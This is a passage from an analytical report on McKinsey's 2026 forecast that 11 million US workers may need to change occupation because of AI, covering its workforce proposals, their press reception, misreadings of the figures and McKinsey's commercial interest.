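Even McKinsey's proposals for steering employers are incomplete. They would influence whom employers hire and train, whereas Brookings also wants to influence how employers use AI, so that it makes workers more valuable instead of replacing them. One way to do this is to change the tax code, which several economists cited by Brookings think favors spending on software over spending on people.

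Brookings warns that retraining alone does not produce good jobs. If 100 displaced workers compete for 90 openings, better training can change who gets hired, but ten will still be without work unless the training leads employers to create more jobs. When there are too few jobs, Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* recommends using revenue from AI to create jobs on a large scale and to support other ways of contributing to the economy. It opposes spending all the money on equal payments to everyone.

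The missing categories matter less if MGI is right that there will be more jobs than workers. In that case, a shorter work week could worsen labor shortages, and brakes could delay useful automation. But brakes might be valuable even without a shortage of jobs. If 11 million people had to change occupation in five years, training programs might not cope, and a slower transition would give the programs time to expand. The brakes states have adopted so far are too narrow to do this. They mostly protect professions such as teaching and therapy, while McKinsey expects most job losses among clerks, sales staff and transportation workers.

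A later paper, Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, favors targeted, adaptive policy over "sweeping intervention" because the effects of AI will be uneven. The June framework also predicts uneven effects, but recommends that governments prepare a wide range of responses. The two approaches could work together if governments prepared the stronger measures in advance and used them only where needed. Targeting would also have to account for people's savings, age, skills and local job market, which Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* lists among the things that determine how badly a layoff hurts them.

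Adaptive policy depends on noticing problems early. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequent data on AI use, better tracking of moves between jobs, and plans for a rapid response. A state could, for instance, release extra training money and income support whenever clerical employment in a region fell by a set amount within six months. A rule based only on layoffs would miss employers who had stopped hiring.

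McKinsey's proposals would fit such a system, but they would need to start before the losses appeared. Training providers can take years to build relationships with employers, so a state that waited for clear evidence of mass displacement might have money but few good programs to spend it on.

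## How did the press and commentators receive the proposals?

Journalists paid far more attention to the report's forecast than to its proposals, and most led with the 11 million workers who might have to change occupations. McKinsey's own partners gave the fullest account of the proposals in the press. Independent commentators rarely discussed whether the proposals would work.

### Coverage from September to November

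Gonzalez's short item for Semafor appeared on the morning of 29 September, the day MGI released the report. It led with the 11 million and added that the vast majority would need substantial retraining. Gonzalez presented retraining as something workers would face and did not propose how to provide it. The item then turned to voters around the world who have soured on AI.

Scripps News, which supplies national stories to local television stations, published two pieces that afternoon. Broderick's (2026) *AI could force 11 million Americans into new careers by 2035* also led with the number of workers. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) showed which jobs are disappearing, which are growing and who would have the hardest time moving between them. This focus is closer to MGI's argument about pathways, although the headline again used the 11 million figure. A station in Buffalo, New York, carried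 the interactive on its website, and one in Lexington, Kentucky, carried Broderick's story.

Fortune's first article, by Gioino, followed on 3 October. It opened with the 36 million jobs lost and 41 million gained, and its headline called the 11 million "the catch." The article is mostly about the forecast and the barriers workers face, especially credentials and location. Gioino also interviewed the urbanist Richard Florida, who seems to be the only outside expert quoted in the coverage.

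On 11 October, Fortune published the commentary by Kutcher and Catlin, which contains proposals for employers, states, colleges and governments. It promotes McKinsey's own research, so it doesn't count as independent reception.

Estrada's newsletter for finance chiefs came out the next day and led with the share of work hours that AI could automate. It included proposals that companies reconsider which qualifications are essential and track both what happens to employees and how much money AI saves. Estrada quoted nobody outside McKinsey, but suggested that finance chiefs also ask how employees use the time AI frees up. Employees might improve customer service, develop new ideas, or just finish their old tasks faster. The answer affects the case for retraining, because a company that wants to take on more work has a better reason to keep its staff than one that only wants the same work done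 in fewer hours.

Mark Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, discussed the proposals on 26 October. A month later, Gioino covered the follow-up by the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility and opened with the greater risk to Black and Latino workers. If people stayed in their current kinds of jobs, total work hours between 2025 and 2035 would grow by 1.4 percent for Latino workers and 2.1 percent for Black workers, compared with 3.4 percent for White workers and 5.8 percent for Asian workers. White workers are also 30 to 50 percent more likely than Black and Latino workers to work in areas where McKinsey expects AI investment to concentrate, such as semiconductors and robotics.

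Duwain Pinder, a McKinsey partner, told Gioino that the central question includes "whose work it replaces." Dropping degree requirements could narrow the gap somewhat, since smaller shares of Black and Latino adults have degrees, but Gioino's article focuses on the projections. It also cites Stanford research which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in some jobs highly exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs.

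### Did the 11 million get more attention than the remedies?

At least seven independent pieces discussed the September report: the Semafor item, two from Scripps News, Gioino's first article, Estrada's newsletter, Neely's post and the State of AI newsletter Neely relied on. Five had the 11 million figure in the headline, and none of the seven headlines mentioned a proposal. Even the headline on Kutcher and Catlin's commentary used the number, adding only that these workers "will need help."

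The articles gave the remedies little space, as did the headlines, though headlines are too short to be a good measure. Estrada reported two proposals and Neely reported one, skills-based hiring. Licensing reform, stackable credentials, published earnings and tax breaks seem to have reached the press only through the commentary.

MGI's presentation partly explains this. The "At a glance" summary by Ramírez and colleagues gives the 11 million figure in its second sentence and contains no recommendations. A reporter working from the summary on release day would have had a striking number but no policies to describe. Kutcher and Catlin's list came 12 days later, when the report was no longer news. Their proposals also lack costs and targets, specifics that journalists could have reported.

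The coverage is less varied than the number of outlets suggests. Fortune published four of the pieces described here, including McKinsey's commentary. Estrada took the 770,000 figure from that commentary, and Neely worked from another newsletter's summary. The 11 million estimate appeared in many places, but every mention comes from the same model, so the repetition isn't evidence that the estimate is right.

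### Richard Florida on past shifts, wellness and moving

Florida is best known for *The Rise of the Creative Class* (2002), a book about the workers who make cities prosper. He told Gioino that the US has been through similar shifts before. He said that most people once worked in agriculture and only 1 percent do now, and that manufacturing's share of the workforce had fallen from 50 or 60 percent to 5 or 6 percent.

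The manufacturing comparison is exaggerated. Factories' share of US payroll jobs peaked at just under 40 percent during the Second World War and is now about 8 percent. Agriculture is a better example of a huge decline, having employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 percent in 2000. Over a century, much of the change could happen as farmers' children chose other work. In McKinsey's forecast the change takes ten years, so many people would have to change jobs mid-career. The history supports MGI's expectation that new jobs will appear, but it is little evidence of whether training or easier licensing would get a 50-year-old clerk into one.

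Florida expects many displaced service workers to find jobs in a broad range of wellness work, including fitness, dermatology and Pilates studios. He thinks some existing service jobs will turn into much better-paid wellness jobs. He is more optimistic than Kutcher and Catlin, who warn that most healthcare support jobs pay badly.

Pay in wellness depends heavily on the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put fitness trainers' median pay at about $46,000 in May 2024, more than most cashiers earned but slightly less than the typical administrative assistant did. Dermatologists earn far more, but need a medical degree and years of further training. A Pilates instructor usually needs no state license, although a studio may ask for a private certificate. Wellness therefore has the same barriers that McKinsey wants employers and states to lower, and growth in the field wouldn't remove them.

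Florida came closest to discussing a proposal when he described how hiring has changed. He said employers used to choose very smart people and watch how they did, but now they also want people who can build the business and work with clients. If he is right, employers may care less about degrees, which would help skills-based hiring. They may also prefer applicants with a record of bringing in customers, which would exclude many people from other fields.

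His remarks about migration are less relevant to the proposals, since help with relocation isn't among McKinsey's main ones. He said that some of the newcomers to Miami are Canadians from Toronto who dislike its conservative politics, and that people in Nashville, where he teaches, enjoy living in "a blue city in a red state."

Florida added that in 2002 he hadn't foreseen how technology would let people spread out. This could help an assistant who becomes a project manager and works from home, though few of the growing jobs can be done remotely.

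### Neely on who should fund the gap

Neely discusses the proposals more directly than anyone else outside McKinsey. He argues that company boards find the net gain of 5 million jobs reassuring because the losses and gains balance, whereas workers experience "the gap between the job they lose and the one they can qualify for." Employers planning for AI usually count the roles that will change or disappear. Neely wants them also to work out who could move into the roles they will need, how long it would take and who would fund the gap. He thinks employers can act on this because skills and credentials are partly within their control.

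Kutcher and Catlin want employers to build apprenticeships and governments to subsidize education, but they don't say how the two should split the cost. Neely asks who should pay but doesn't answer the question either.

The answer depends partly on what the employer requires. In the earlier examples, four years of full-time study cost an aspiring project manager about $240,000, while training a project coordinator cost the employer roughly $15,000. The jobs are not identical, but the difference in cost is large enough to matter. A company that requires a degree can end up replacing training it could afford to provide with education that few workers can afford.

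This is a reason to settle the requirement before deciding who pays. If the employer drops the degree, it can reasonably fund the training, perhaps with public help to offset the risk that rivals hire the worker away. If the law requires the credential, the employer has less control over the cost, and the case for a public subsidy is stronger.

Neely warns that the percentages describe the US and shouldn't be applied to Australia. He advises companies on technology and AI governance, so he has a commercial reason to present pathways as a problem employers can solve by planning.

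### Misreadings of the figures

Several accounts changed the meaning of MGI's numbers, usually by leaving out a qualification.

| Wording | Where it appears | More accurate reading |
|---|---|---|
| 11 million workers may need to "change jobs" | Gonzalez | They may need to change occupation |
| The 11 million would move because of AI and automation | Broderick | Broader structural trends also contribute |
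| 770,000 workers a year may need to change occupation | Estrada | 770,000 a year may need to move to another occupational group |
| One in seven workers has a direct pathway | Ramírez and colleagues | One in seven transitioning workers has one |
| Skill gaps or credentials "block" unpaved paths | Gioino | They make the paths difficult, and a severe barrier can block a path of any grade |
| 11 million people "will have to start over" | Headline of the State of AI newsletter | They might have to move, and some of their skills would usually carry over |

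Changing jobs is very different from changing occupations. US employers hire roughly five million people a month, so 11 million job changes would take only a little over two months. Most of those people stay in the same line of work, and a cashier who moves from one supermarket to another doesn't need new skills.

The mistake about the 770,000 workers is understandable, because Kutcher and Catlin write that these workers must "cross occupational lines," which could describe any change of occupation. Only the first half of their sentence, about people who stay within an occupational group, makes the meaning clear. Gioino described the moves correctly, as jumps into a different field, such as from retail to healthcare.

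A national plan that counted only 770,000 people changing occupation each year would leave out about 330,000 others, though many of them might need less training because they would stay in a familiar field. The figure of 3.6 times the historical rate also applies only to moves between groups, not to all changes of occupation.

MGI's wording makes it easy to misapply the "one in seven" figure to the whole workforce. Ramírez and colleagues write that "only one in seven workers has a direct pathway to new work" just after referring to almost every worker in the US economy. A seventh of the workforce would be about 22 million people, twice as many as MGI expects to change occupation. The summary makes clear elsewhere that the share applies to transitioning workers, and Gioino and Neely both applied it to that group.

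### Missing responses and McKinsey's commercial interest

As of early December 2026, there were no known responses to the proposals from unions, colleges, HR publications or public officials. Any that exist haven't become part of the wider discussion. No economist outside McKinsey appears to have published an assessment of the package either. It would be especially useful to hear from states and colleges, which would have to carry out much of the package and could say which parts are practical.

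Other organizations published on the same problem without responding to McKinsey. Brookings' paper on workforce policy was online by 23 September, six days before McKinsey's report. Equitable Growth's November proposals continued its earlier work on displaced workers.

McKinsey also earns money from workforce consulting. Its client services page *workforce development* lists research and articles alongside the consulting work, including MGI's 2017 forecast, an interview about how California's community colleges work with businesses to retrain workers, and an article on what governments can do in a workforce system. Kutcher and Catlin want employers, colleges and governments to act, and all three are potential McKinsey clients.

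McKinsey also advises companies on adopting AI. Its forecast of more jobs overall, with a difficult transition that good planning can ease, suits a firm that sells help with both automation and retraining. No critic seems to have raised this conflict of interest when discussing the report.

MGI states that McKinsey's partners fund its research and that no business or government commissions it. This protects it from pressure by a particular client, but the partners still profit from the firm's consulting. This financial interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, and a company can drop a degree requirement without hiring a consultant. But it justifies more caution about claims that would encourage clients to spend money, such as Kutcher and Catlin's unsupported claim that apprenticeships and practical assessments cost little.
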